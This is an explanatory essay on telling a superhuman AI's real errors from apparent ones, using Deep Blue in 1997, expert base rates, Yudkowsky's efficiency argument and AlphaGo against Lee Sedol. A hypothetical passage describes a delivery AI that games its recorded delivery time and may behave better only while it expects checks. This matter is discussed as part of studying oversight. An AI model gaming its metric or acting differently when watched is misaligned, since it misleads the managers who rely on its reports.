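# Judging superhuman AI by human ideas of error: when an apparent mistake is real, and how to test a system that experts cannot follow

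## What it means to call a stronger player's move a mistake, and Deep Blue's rook move of 1997

A computer system is superhuman at a defined task, such as winning games of chess, when it beats the best human experts on average. It can still make bad decisions, as long as its human rivals make more of them or worse ones. Chess programs reached this level around the turn of the century and Go programs in the 2010s, and people now face a similar situation with systems that read medical scans or write mathematical proofs. Such systems are hard to evaluate because nobody who could check a decision is as good at the task as the system that made it. When an expert calls one of its decisions a mistake, the expert may have found a fault or may have failed to follow a better idea.

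An early and much-retold case comes from chess. In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a six-game match in Manhattan by 3½–2½ to Deep Blue, a computer that a small team at IBM had spent years building. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, put its speed at roughly 200 million positions a second. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before, and most experts had expected him to score at least four points this time.

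### The rook move in game 1

Kasparov won the first game. On his 44th move he advanced a pawn, leaving two pawns side by side, each two steps from becoming a queen and supported by a rook and a bishop. Deep Blue replied by moving a rook from the middle of the board to Kasparov's back row, where it did nothing to slow the pawns. Kasparov pushed one of them again and the IBM team resigned.

The natural alternative was a check with the same rook. Grandmaster John Nunn analysed it in 1997, in notes reprinted in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014). Nunn marks one king move as Kasparov's right reply and follows it until a pawn becomes a queen. So the check would probably have lost too, but more slowly, and only if Kasparov had found that reply.

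The usual explanation for why the program did not give the check comes from Nate Silver, an American statistician who interviewed Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, for his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. A reader called Shams copied the passage onto the Chessgames page *Deep Blue (Computer)*. In Silver's account, the program failed to select a move, so a last-resort routine picked one at random. Campbell told Silver that the team had seen the bug once before, in a test game earlier in 1997, and believed they had fixed it, but had missed one case.

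The bug is well documented. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, described it in his book *Behind Deep Blue* ten years before Silver did. The chess programmer Robert Hyatt first dismissed the whole story as nonsense in a forum discussion, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, but accepted that the bug was real when another participant quoted Hsu's pages. According to Hsu, the program had settled on the check, but the bug made it play the other rook move. The same fault, which involved how the program handled its time limit, had already made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training game. A colleague of Hsu's fixed it the night after game 1.

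Campbell told the story again on American public radio, to Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He said the program was calculating a move to prolong the game and switched at the last second to a completely different one. This is closer to Hsu's account than to Silver's, in which the program had no move ready. The difference is small. All the testimony comes from inside the team, but engineers have little reason to invent an embarrassing fault in their own machine.

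How Kasparov took the move is much less certain. Silver's claim is that he found it so strange that he put it down to superior intelligence. There is a rationale for such a reading. If the check loses by force anyway, a program that had searched all the way to the end would have no reason to prefer it, so an apparently pointless move could be the trace of a very long calculation. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic of it. But Kasparov, speaking to Foo through his aide Mig Greengard, called the story ridiculous and denied that the move had any effect on his later play. Schaeffer and Plaat, writing in the year of the match, leave the rook move out of their account of game 1 altogether and say that Deep Blue's play in it had exactly matched Kasparov's expectations. (A man can of course puzzle over a move for an evening and play no worse for it the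 next day, so the denial does not quite contradict Campbell.)

### Game 2, and a confusion in the press

Silver goes further and says the rook move is the likely reason Kasparov resigned game 2 in a position he could probably have drawn. Campbell told Foo something similar, but as a theory, and said he did not know whether it was true. Hyatt called it idle speculation. Kasparov named game 2 as the decisive game, and the play in that game explains his state of mind without reference to game 1.

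On moves 36 and 37 Deep Blue could have sent its queen forward and won material, and Kasparov was sure that any computer would do so. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and then placed a bishop in the centre, which shut down Black's only counterplay. Nunn noted that most programs of the time, including the leading commercial ones, went for the material, and that Black would then have had considerable play for the two pawns lost. During the match Kasparov suggested that humans had been helping the machine, and afterwards he wrote of "a very human sense of danger".

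The explanation was more ordinary. Hyatt reproduced Deep Blue's log for move 37, in which the queen move ranked first until the search reached its eleventh level. Its score then fell from 55 to 32 (presumably hundredths of a pawn), and the bishop move overtook it with a score of 37. Hyatt's own program, on old hardware, also lowered the queen move's score within seconds and settled on the bishop move within half a minute. Hyatt thought that the plan Kasparov expected did not win a pawn and that Kasparov had miscalculated.

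On move 44, Deep Blue moved its king to the wrong square. Nunn marks the move as a mistake and judges that the other square would have won. Kasparov could then have sacrificed a bishop and forced a draw by perpetual check, but he resigned one move later. Players on the internet found the draw that night, and his team waited until lunch the next day to tell him. Schaeffer and Plaat report that he thought for five minutes before accepting that the position was a draw.

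Deep Blue played two faulty 44th moves in the match, a random rook move in game 1 and a miscalculated king move in game 2, with a much-admired bishop move between them. Journalists have confused these moves ever since. World Chess' *A Documentary about the Epic Match Between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue* (2014) places Silver's story at the 44th move of game 2. In a 2012 article for Wired, Klint Finley quoted the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise for an incredibly refined defensive move, which must be from game 2, but attributed it to the bug. TIME's *Did Deep Blue Beat Kasparov Because of a System Glitch?* repeats the claim, citing Wired, and adds that the machine had too many options and no clear preference. This is also doubtful, because Hsu explained in *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE* that when two moves scored the same, the program took whichever it had found first.

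The mix-up does more harm than a wrong game number usually would, because it makes the best-founded move of the match, one that other programs can reproduce from the position, look like an accident that fooled Kasparov.

### Two opposite misreadings

An apparent error is a decision that a human observer judges to be a mistake. A real error is a decision that gives the system a lower chance of reaching the goal people judge it by than an available alternative would. Ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. For a chess position, it is the result of best play by both sides.

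Observers can mistake a good decision for a blunder because they cannot see what it achieves, as commentators did with some of the moves that AlphaGo, a Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Observers can also mistake a real error for a deep move because they assume that so strong a player must have had a reason for it.

If Silver is right, the rook move is an example of weakness taken for strength. A better-attested example is Kasparov's resignation in game 2, in a position he could have drawn. According to Greengard, Kasparov did not look for the draw because he did not believe a computer would allow it. Against a human, he would have tried for the draw, thinking his opponent might have slipped. Schaeffer and Plaat give a simpler reason, that he had been outplayed all game and did not want to prolong the humiliation. Both may be true. If he had drawn game 2 and every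 other result had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3, although the other results are unlikely to have stayed the same. A commentator for the University of Alberta (1997) thought the missed draw had badly shaken Kasparov for the rest of the match.

The look of a move is a poor guide to whether it is a real mistake. Deep Blue and its smaller sibling each once gave up a pawn with no compensation that a spectator could see. In the first game of the 1996 match, Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where Kasparov could easily capture it. TIME recounts that Kasparov felt he could smell a new kind of intelligence, and later learned that the search had run far enough to find that Deep Blue would win the material back many moves on. In the 1997 training game, the smaller version gave away a pawn in a promising position because of the time-control bug.

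It is also unclear whether the rook move was a real error. If the goal is the best result the position allows against perfect play, the move changed nothing, provided Nunn's analysis holds, because Kasparov was winning both before and after it. If the goal is the best practical chance against a fallible human, the move was a small real error, because the check would at least have given Kasparov an opportunity to go wrong. In either case, the moves that lost game 1 came earlier, and the famous rook move had almost no effect on the result. Schaeffer and Plaat mention that later analysis found a draw for Deep Blue after the exchange of queens, around move 35.

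### What winning proves

End-to-end evaluation avoids these arguments by judging a system on its final results, such as games won, rather than on its individual decisions. Chess ratings work this way. The great advantage is that the evaluator does not need to understand the moves, so someone weaker than Deep Blue can still see that it won.

Enough games will therefore establish which player is stronger, but not which moves were good, because a result depends on the errors of both sides. Campbell told the historian Dag Spicer in *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) that a program can be better than the best player in the world and still fail to win every game, since chess without mistakes probably ends in a draw and a win relies on the opponent's mistakes. Both of Deep Blue's wins in 1997 support his point. In game 2 Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue had given away its winning advantage.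 In game 6 he seems to have played two familiar opening moves in the wrong order, and his position was lost almost at once.

The match was also only six games long, and Deep Blue won two of the three that were not drawn. A fair coin comes up heads at least twice in three tosses half the time, so the match alone is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player on average. Campbell seems to have been realistic about this. He told Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that he had thought a drawn match the most likely result and still expected one before the last game.

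Suppose a superhuman program makes real errors on only 1% of its moves. A chess game often lasts 40 moves, so if the errors are independent, the chance of playing a whole game without one is 0.99 to the 40th power, or about 0.67. About a third of its games will therefore contain at least one error, including many that it wins. An excellent record is compatible with regular errors, and it doesn't show which moves they were.

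Asking the designers whether a particular move was bad does not help much either, which leaves the question to an expert again. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, a Scientific American interview about the 1996 match, Campbell said that the machine's choices were hard to explain because each came from a search of something like 20 billion moves. Hsu added that the team could see only one line of that search. He also admitted that the same program in the same position on the same hardware might behave differently on a second run, because its processors worked in parallel.

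### How much an expert's objection is worth

How seriously to take the expert's answer depends partly on arithmetic. The rates in this example are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. Suppose a system makes real errors in 1% of its decisions. An expert reviews the decisions one at a time and objects to 80% of the real errors and 5% of the good decisions.

Out of 10,000 decisions, 100 are real errors, and the expert objects to 80 of them. The expert also objects to 495 of the 9,900 good decisions. Of these 575 objections, only 80, or about 14%, are right, and in the rest the expert has mistaken a good decision for an error.

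An expert who catches four errors in five and accepts 95% of a stronger player's good decisions is doing very well. But good decisions outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so a 5% rate of false alarms produces more wrong objections than right ones. If the same expert objected to only 0.1% of the good decisions, 10,000 decisions would produce about 10 false alarms and the same 80 correct objections, and an objection would be right about 89% of the time.

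Write *e* for the system's error rate, *h* for the share of real errors to which the expert objects, and *f* for the share of good decisions to which the expert objects, which is the false-alarm rate. The odds that an objection is right are then

$$\frac{e}{1-e} \times \frac{h}{f}$$

For small *e* this is roughly *eh/f*. An objection is more likely right than wrong when the false-alarm rate is below about *h* times the error rate, or about 0.8% here. The weight of an objection therefore depends on the ratio of the expert's false-alarm rate to the system's error rate. The table holds *h* at 80% and varies the other two rates.

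| System's error rate | Expert objects to 5% of good decisions | Expert objects to 1% | Expert objects to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% of objections are right | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 14% | 45% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 7% | 44% |

Down each column, the expert's skill stays the same while the system improves, and the expert goes from being usually right to almost always wrong when calling a decision a mistake. In practice the decline would probably be steeper, because a stronger system's good decisions are likely to look odder, which would raise the false-alarm rate. The argument that people should presume a superintelligence's apparent mistakes to be their own starts from the far end of this progression, where the system is efficient, meaning that it makes no error a given observer could systematically predict in advance.

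An expert's objection that is right 14% of the time is still useful, because it raises the chance that the decision is a real error from 1% to 14%. That is a poor reason to overrule the system, but it does justify spending an hour checking if checking is easy and the decision matters. When the expert doesn't object, a real error becomes less likely. Of the 9,425 decisions that the expert lets pass, 20 are real errors, about 0.2%.

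Humility by itself does not improve these numbers. If the expert, impressed by the system's record, becomes ten times more reluctant to object, the expert will object to 8% of the real errors and 0.5% of the good decisions. The ratio between these rates is unchanged, so an objection is still right only 14% of the time, but 92 of the 100 real errors now go through instead of 20. If Greengard is right, Kasparov made this adjustment during game 2, and after the bishop move he doubted all apparent computer mistakes, including the real one that would have saved him. He needed to get better at telling real errors from good moves, which would have lowered *f* without lowering *h*.

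Part of that ability is knowing that an expert's false-alarm rate depends on the kind of position. A grandmaster who sees a rook move away while two pawns advance to the last row can calculate the consequences to the end, and will seldom be wrong to object. The same grandmaster judging whether to take a pawn or keep a position closed relies on general impressions of what happens twenty moves later, and a program with a deep search will often be more accurate. A single average rate would overstate how often the expert is wrong to object in the first case and understate it in the second.

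Estimating any of these rates requires decisions that have been shown to be right or wrong without relying on the expert's opinion. In 1997, chess players across the internet spent a night analyzing one position, and their result was not final. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* describes the position in which Kasparov resigned as only "possibly drawn".

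## The argument that a superintelligence's apparent mistakes are probably ours

If a system keeps improving and the expert who reviews it does not, a growing share of the expert's objections will be wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, considers the extreme case of superintelligence, a system far better than any human at practically every mental task. He thinks a person who sees a flaw in its plan should usually conclude that the flaw is in their own understanding.

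The fullest statement of the argument is *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a mid-2010s page on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky helped set up to explain difficult subjects. He very probably wrote the page, since he wrote most of the site's material on AI and reused the page's examples, including an uncle with a stock tip, in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. Those resources restate the argument under the title *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*.

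### Two kinds of efficiency

Efficiency is the absence of errors that a given observer could systematically predict. The Arbital page describes two forms of it, and an agent may have either form in one domain but not in another.

Epistemic efficiency means that an observer cannot predict the direction in which an agent's estimates will be off. In Yudkowsky's example, a superintelligence will not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but nobody should expect its estimate to be 10% too high. The system could use any reasoning that led a person to expect this, and would lower its estimate accordingly.

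Let *X* be the true value, *A* the agent's estimate and *I* everything the observer knows, including *A*. One way to write the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[X - A \mid I] = 0$$

where the average runs over real cases and not over the observer's beliefs about them. The errors themselves may be large. An agent whose estimates are 30% out, too high as often as too low and with no clue as to which, is efficient relative to that observer. An agent whose estimates are always exactly 5% too high is far more accurate but not efficient, because the observer can divide every figure by 1.05 and do better.

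Instrumental efficiency is about choices. On the Arbital page, an agent is instrumentally efficient in a domain if its strategy always does at least as well, in expectation and by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of. The 2025 version is looser and requires only that the observer cannot predict any of the ways in which the agent falls short. One lucky human idea that beats the agent's choice violates the first definition, but a person would have to have such ideas reliably to violate the second. The second is easier to defend and fits the general definition better.

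Both versions are relative to someone. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is efficient relative to most people, who cannot find better moves than his on their own, but not relative to Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an ordinary advantage in skill is not enough. A moderately better opponent will usually beat you but will sometimes make blunders that you correctly recognize. The gap has to be so large that when a move looks bad to you, you doubt your own analysis.

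Perfect players of tic-tac-toe exist, but the Arbital author denied that the chess programs of the time were efficient relative to humanity as a whole, even though they were far ahead of every human. In his view, some of their apparent mistakes were real, and nobody should dismiss out of hand a person's claim to have found a better move. He did think that ordinary players should treat a chess program as efficient relative to themselves, but he made an exception for an international grandmaster with hours to think.

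### The comparison with stock prices

Yudkowsky's main precedent is the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices in heavily traded markets already reflect what traders know. He applies it only to short-term prices, arguing that anyone who thinks they can reliably predict 10% moves over one month in the shares of the largest American companies is mistaken, and that any theory of the economy that requires such moves to be predictable is wrong too.

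The uncle in the 2025 version buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he enjoyed Super Mario, but the people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too. If nobody in finance had heard of it, the first fund to find out would have profited by buying shares until its trades corrected the price. This has nearly always happened before the uncle buys.

Prices can still be badly wrong, and sharp corrections happen, but people can't reliably predict when. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred to call such prices inexploitable. They concede exceptions, since some of their friends made good money by foreseeing what COVID lockdowns would do to the market. So even in markets, the best precedent for the argument, efficiency is only a strong tendency.

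The comparison with the stock market supports less than it first seems to, and the Arbital page itself gives much of the reason. A market is hard to beat because traders who find an error can profit from it, and their trades correct the price. Where nobody can profit from correcting an error, it lasts, however clever the people who notice it. For example, a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive whom many traders had considered a mistake for years. Those traders had no way to profit from replacing the executive themselves. A single AI system has no rivals earning money by correcting its errors, so it has to find and remove them itself, and the stock market is not evidence that it will.

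Markets also do not choose strategies. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market that would design a nuclear reactor at least as good as any a person could propose beforehand. The analogy with markets therefore applies only to estimates, and the precedents for choices come from games.

Companies can be superhuman at a task without being efficient, a contrast with superintelligences that Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* sets out in more detail. Thousands of people can share the work of designing an airliner, so Boeing can design a much better one than even its best engineer could alone, which makes it superhuman in the sense that matters here. Strategy doesn't divide up so well. If a company the size of Microsoft had taken up Go in 2010, it could have picked out its best player, but it would probably not have played far above that person's level. Outsiders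 can often see a better strategy for a company than the one it is pursuing.

### What follows from seeing a better plan

The usual illustration is a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. Suppose somebody argues that it will follow plan X, and a listener thinks of plan Y, which seems to yield more paperclips. According to Arbital, the listener should conclude that the AI will not choose X, or that if it does, Y has an unexpected flaw or X is worth more than it appeared. The AI will not necessarily choose Y either, because it may have found a better plan than both.

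The 2025 resources apply this to the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which an AI tries to exterminate humanity by lifting a city with rockets and dropping it. In December 2024 Yudkowsky and Soares asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether Ultron had more effective methods. It listed many, including an engineered virus. A machine with Ultron's abilities should have been able to think of them too.

The argument is persuasive as a rule for judging predictions, because the person making the prediction has already supposed a very capable system, and the flaw is one that a cinema audience spots at once. The Arbital article makes the same point when it refers to something obvious to a human who thinks about the problem for five minutes.

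The rule is weaker when a real system has chosen X, because two more explanations are possible. The system may not be efficient relative to this observer, or it may be pursuing something other than paperclips. The Arbital list omits both because its author assumes they are false. The system's choice of X over an apparently better Y is some evidence for each. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the observer has checked Y and on why anyone believed the system was efficient. Someone who has calculated Y to the end, or worked on it for a month, has a much stronger case than someone who has thought about it briefly. If the belief in the system's efficiency rested only on a long record of wins, it was not very secure, since a system can have such a record and still make regular errors.

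### A short proof and its premises

A comment of uncertain authorship on the Arbital page contains an attempted proof that every superintelligence is efficient. The first premise is that an AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew of. The second is that predicting the errors left in one's own predictions is a task like any other, so a superintelligence is by definition better at it than humans are.

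Suppose, then, that people can predict some remaining error in the system's answers. By the second premise the system can predict it too, so it knows of a bias in its own answers. By the first premise it would have corrected that bias, which contradicts the supposition. (The comment's last line has "efficient" where the argument requires "inefficient", but the meaning is clear.)

The second premise is weaker, because "better at a task" normally means better on average, and the proof needs more than that. Suppose a system correctly predicts its own errors in 90% of cases and the best human does so in 60%. The human could still be right in some or all of the 10% where the system is wrong. If those cases share a recognizable feature, people can predict the system's errors there, so the system is not efficient, even though it is much better than people at the task overall. Defining a superintelligence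 as better in every case would repair the premise, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion, and it would still be difficult to find out whether any actual system fits the definition.

People may also have information that the system lacks. Suppose a program uses fault reports to estimate how long railway repairs will take, but never receives the records of finished jobs. The depot staff notice that its estimates for one type of locomotive are always two days too short. They are no better at estimating than the program, but they can spot the error because they know how long the repairs took.

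The first premise holds only if the system can change its answers and aims for accuracy. Many programs stay fixed after release, so a known bias remains until engineers retrain them. Checking an answer for bias takes computation, and a program with a few seconds per decision may not have time for it. A system that issues flood warnings might overstate the danger on purpose, because a missed flood does more harm than a false alarm. Knowing about a bias is also not always enough to remove it, just as people who know they are habitually late often continue to be late.

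The proof is good within these limits. If a system receives the same information as its critics, can revise its answers and aims at accuracy, any pattern people find in its errors should disappear soon after the system learns of it. Extending the proof from estimates to choices also requires that the system consider the strategy the human has in mind. The Arbital page includes this requirement, stating that an instrumentally efficient agent must search at least as wide a space of strategies as humans could. An agent that considers the human's strategy and values it without predictable bias will choose that strategy or one it expects to do at least as well.

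### Whether safety arguments need efficiency

Another commenter, probably the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, doubted that the concept was worth so much attention. Yudkowsky probably wrote the reply, though the evidence for both names is circumstantial. The commenter mentions long-standing disagreements about safety with the person he is addressing, and Christiano (2015) argued with Yudkowsky about a related question on the same site, in comments that both signed.

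The objector had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that depended on epistemic efficiency, which he took to mean roughly being smarter than humans in every way. People usually discuss systems that are smarter in only some ways. He did not think that reaching efficiency changed the nature of the safety problem or of a system's economic value. He thought it changed only how hard it was for humans to do anything useful. Many interesting effects would therefore follow from efficiency, but almost none required it. He even thought that assuming efficiency made the safety problem easier, and as a first step he was willing to assume it relative to an average college graduate.

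The reply concedes that efficiency is a very powerful property, and often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires. But efficiency is plausible for a system with enough cognitive power, and it gives a short answer to people who predict that a powerful AI will act on a plan that a human could improve. It also separates a superintelligence from weaker things such as corporations. The reply goes too far in claiming that an AI that is not efficient at chess cannot play superhuman chess, because the page itself describes chess programs that were superhuman without being efficient relative to all humans. The claim may refer only to efficiency relative to an ordinary player.

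If the objector is right, systems will be powerful enough to matter before people have good reason to presume that every apparent error is their own. In the signed exchange, Christiano uses a small model to show how little a modest inefficiency might affect the outcome. Two AI projects compete, and the more productive one wins. If their productivity varies at random, with a standard deviation of a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. He was asking whether an AI with human values could still compete if it were slightly less efficient than its rivals. The model also implies that nobody could detect such a handicap from a few wins and losses.

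### Erring and having a different goal

Instrumental efficiency depends on the system's own preferences, whereas a real error depends on the goal by which people judge the system. In chess the two nearly coincide, because programmers build chess programs to win, but in other domains they can differ.

Suppose a company asks an AI to deliver parcels quickly, but training has given it the goal of a low *recorded* delivery time. It starts to mark parcels as delivered when the van leaves the depot. This is a real error by the managers' standard, even though it serves the system's own goal very well. A manager who assumes that such a capable system has reasons for what it does will be right, but the parcels will still be late. The managers will soon be able to predict which parcels it will mark early, but that does not refute its efficiency, because it is not failing at its own goal. The presumption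 that apparent mistakes are ours is about the system's competence, so it gives the managers no reason to accept a decision that serves a different goal from theirs.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, disputes that a system could be very capable and have goals that look insane. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* he considers an AI that tries to make people happy by forcibly rewiring their brains. If a person proposed this, he writes, most others would take it as a sign of insanity, so it seems inconsistent to call the AI superintelligent. He has a point if the system is trying to do what people mean by benevolence, because it would then have grossly mistaken the meaning of the word. Any bystander could predict that mistake, and an efficient system makes no mistakes that bystanders can predict. The argument doesn't apply to a system with a different goal, such as a high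 level of measured happiness. That system could predict people's objections and rewire their brains anyway.

Researchers disagree about how easily a very capable system could have such a goal. Yudkowsky was 99% confident in orthogonality, roughly the claim that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. Christiano thought 99% was far too high, though he still called a weaker form of the claim very likely.

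This argument can also be used to explain away real mistakes. Katja Grace, a researcher who runs AI Impacts, points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that "goal-directed" is a vague term. One precise version is utility maximization, which means always doing whatever scores highest on some measure, given one's beliefs. But if observers can choose the measure afterwards, every decision maximizes something. A chess program that loses by pushing the same pawn over and over is efficient if its goal is to push that pawn. Calling a system efficient is therefore uninformative unless someone names the goal first.

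Once the goal is named, a rough way to tell an error from a different goal is to give the system the information it seems to be missing. If the delivery system had confused two kinds of record, it should stop once someone explains the difference, but if its goal is a low recorded time, the explanation gives it no reason to stop. The test can miss a different goal, because a system that has one may behave better only while it expects people to check.

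### What would count as a counterexample

Efficiency allows for errors, so a single blunder does not disprove it, just as a crash does not disprove that prices are hard to predict. A known error rate does not disprove it either. In the earlier example of a chess program that errs on 1% of its moves, an observer who knew the rate but not which moves were bad could not improve on the program. To disprove efficiency, people would have to repeatedly identify, in advance, which decisions will be wrong and what would be better.

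Suppose an observer claims that a system's estimates for some class of questions are too high. If the system is efficient relative to that observer and its errors are symmetrical, each new estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The chance that at least 15 of the next 20 are too high is about 2%. Such a result would be fairly good evidence against efficiency, provided that the observer made the claim before seeing the results. An observer who tries 50 useless rules for predicting the system's errors on the same 20 old cases should expect about one to do this well by luck.

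The size of the errors matters as well as their number. The Arbital page mentions traders who make steady money by selling options until one loss wipes out all their gains. A proposed correction to an AI's decisions could work the same way. Suppose it gains one unit in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 150 in the other. It loses 51 units per hundred cases on average, but a trial of 20 independent cases has an 82% chance of including no losing case.

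Whether a system's errors can be found also depends on the observer. An amateur cannot find Magnus Carlsen's errors alone but can find many of them with the help of Stockfish, a chess engine. When a team oversees an AI system, the relevant observer is the whole team, with its records, its other programs and as much time as it can spare. A system may be efficient relative to each person on the team and still make errors that the team can predict. The best-known example is KataGo, a superhuman Go program that a strong amateur can beat repeatedly with a strategy worked out in advance.

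## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016: moves wrongly and rightly called mistakes

KataGo builds on methods that DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, first developed for AlphaGo. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won four of them. Professionals commenting live suspected that several of AlphaGo's moves were mistakes, but there was no stronger player at the time who could check. Today's programs are stronger than that version of AlphaGo and can be used to check its moves, though they can also be wrong.

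In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, with Black going first, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), White received 7.5 extra points to make up for moving second. This made a draw impossible, and the smallest possible win was half a point.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

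AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. The policy network gave each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, so this probability was roughly the chance that such a player would choose the move. The value network estimated each side's chance of winning from a given position.

Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul, gave figures for its training in a talk at Leiden University in June 2016. Go players shared notes on the talk in wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*. The policy network learned from 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs, and DeepMind then improved it by having it play against itself. The value network learned from 30 million self-play games which positions tend to lead to wins.

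The search tries out possible continuations one line at a time. In the version DeepMind published, each new line begins with the move *a* that has the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

*P(a)* is the policy network's probability for the move, *N(a)* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total for all moves in the position, and *c* is a constant. *Q(a)* is the average result of the lines that began with the move. Each result mixes the value network's estimate of the position at the end of the line with the outcome of a fast, rough playout from there to the end of the game. When time is up, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

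The search is slow to try a move that humans hardly ever play, because *P(a)* is tiny. But the second term keeps growing while the search explores other moves, so it eventually tries this one, and if the results are good, *Q(a)* leads it to try the move again. Human habits therefore affect the order in which the program examines moves, but given enough time, they have much less influence on which one it plays.

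### Move 37 of game 2

AlphaGo had Black in game 2, and its move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players normally make a shoulder hit one line lower, because on the fifth line it lets the opponent build a wide strip of territory underneath. Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, assuming that somebody had entered the move wrongly. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply.

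A Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture says that Move 37 went against all conventional teaching and that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a human choosing it. That figure is an estimate of how likely a human was to play the move, not how good the move was. More than 300 moves were legal, and the policy network would have given most of them tiny probabilities too, usually because they were terrible. Bailey reasons in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that Move 37 must have had a very high average result in the search to outweigh its low probability. Bailey also asks whether AlphaGo would have played it in a rerun, since the search involves some chance.

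KataGo, which is much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, rates move 37 as good but not decisive. Its estimate of the game barely changes over that move and the next two or three. Other moves were about as good, and Lee's reply was sound. The move looked unthinkable to professionals, but KataGo learned mainly from self-play, and its policy network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. That is 2,500 times AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play it.

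The commentators who took the move for a slip were therefore wrong, but it has since been overrated. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean professional who commentated on game 2, blamed Lee's defeat on mistakes he made in overtime. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities until he saw this move, which he said was surely creative. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still presents the move as the moment that showed what the techniques could do. It may have been, but a surprising and sound move could have shown that without being the best on the board.

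KataGo's evaluations can also be wrong. Nobody has solved Go on the full board, and KataGo has weaknesses of its own, including the one that amateurs exploit. But move 37 is a good case for trusting it. The move depended on judging which of several balanced positions would turn out better over the next 50 to 100 moves, with no fight to calculate, and programs are far better than people at such judgments. Programs are weakest in sharp fights with one correct sequence, where top professionals still occasionally calculate better. A professional's objection to a quiet move therefore deserves less weight than an objection to a move in the middle of a fight.

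### Slack moves and the margin of victory

Go players call a move slack if it gains less than it could, for example by securing territory that was already safe. AlphaGo made many endgame moves that looked slack. Redmond later reviewed games AlphaGo had played against itself and often found the leading side carelessly giving points away. A lead of 2.5 points might shrink to half a point over the last 20 moves, but the leader still won.

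The main reason is that AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning, not its margin of victory, as Anders Kierulf, who wrote the Go program SmartGo, explains in *Wishful Thinking*. In training, a win by half a point counted as much as a win by 30.

Suppose AlphaGo is near the end of a game and has two options. It can settle the last disputed corner quietly, which leaves it half a point ahead with a 99% chance of winning. Or it can fight for the corner, which would put it ten points ahead if the fight succeeded but lowers its chance of winning to 95%. Over 100 such games, it would lose about five by fighting and one by playing the quiet move.

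A commentator who counts points will mark the quiet move as a loss of 9.5 points. By average margin the commentator is right. If a failed fight loses the game by ten points, fighting yields 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 points on average, and the quiet move yields about half a point. But the goal by which people judge a Go program is winning, so the fight is the real error. (Professionals also play safe when they are ahead, but they have to judge the risk by feel, and usually count points as a substitute.)

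In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point in the first game of a three-game match. The margin is weak evidence of how close Ke came to winning, because AlphaGo was not designed to maximise its score. Tom's Hardware's *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player* nevertheless treated it as a sign of a close game.

This defence doesn't cover every slack move. Some of the points that AlphaGo gave away bought no extra safety at all. A simple model explains how this can happen. Let *d* be the lead in points and suppose that the chance of winning is

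$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

In an even game, a move that loses two points lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 12%. With a lead of ten points, the same mistake lowers it by about 0.03 percentage points. An estimate from an imperfect network and a limited search is too coarse to reflect such a small difference, so the program chooses between the good move and the careless one more or less arbitrarily.

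Giving up points carelessly is harmless only if the program's estimate of its winning chances is right. Extra points protect against a misjudgment elsewhere on the board, and a program that rates a lost position at 99% has given up that protection for nothing. But programmers had found that maximising the margin outright makes for weaker play, as the example of the corner suggests. Many later programs, including KataGo, estimate the score as well as the winner and give the score a small weight, and their endgames look more normal to people.

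### Game 4 and the mistake at move 79

AlphaGo won the first three games. In game 4 it again played Black, and it had the better position for the first half of the game. At move 78 Lee wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. AlphaGo answered badly and resigned after 180 moves.

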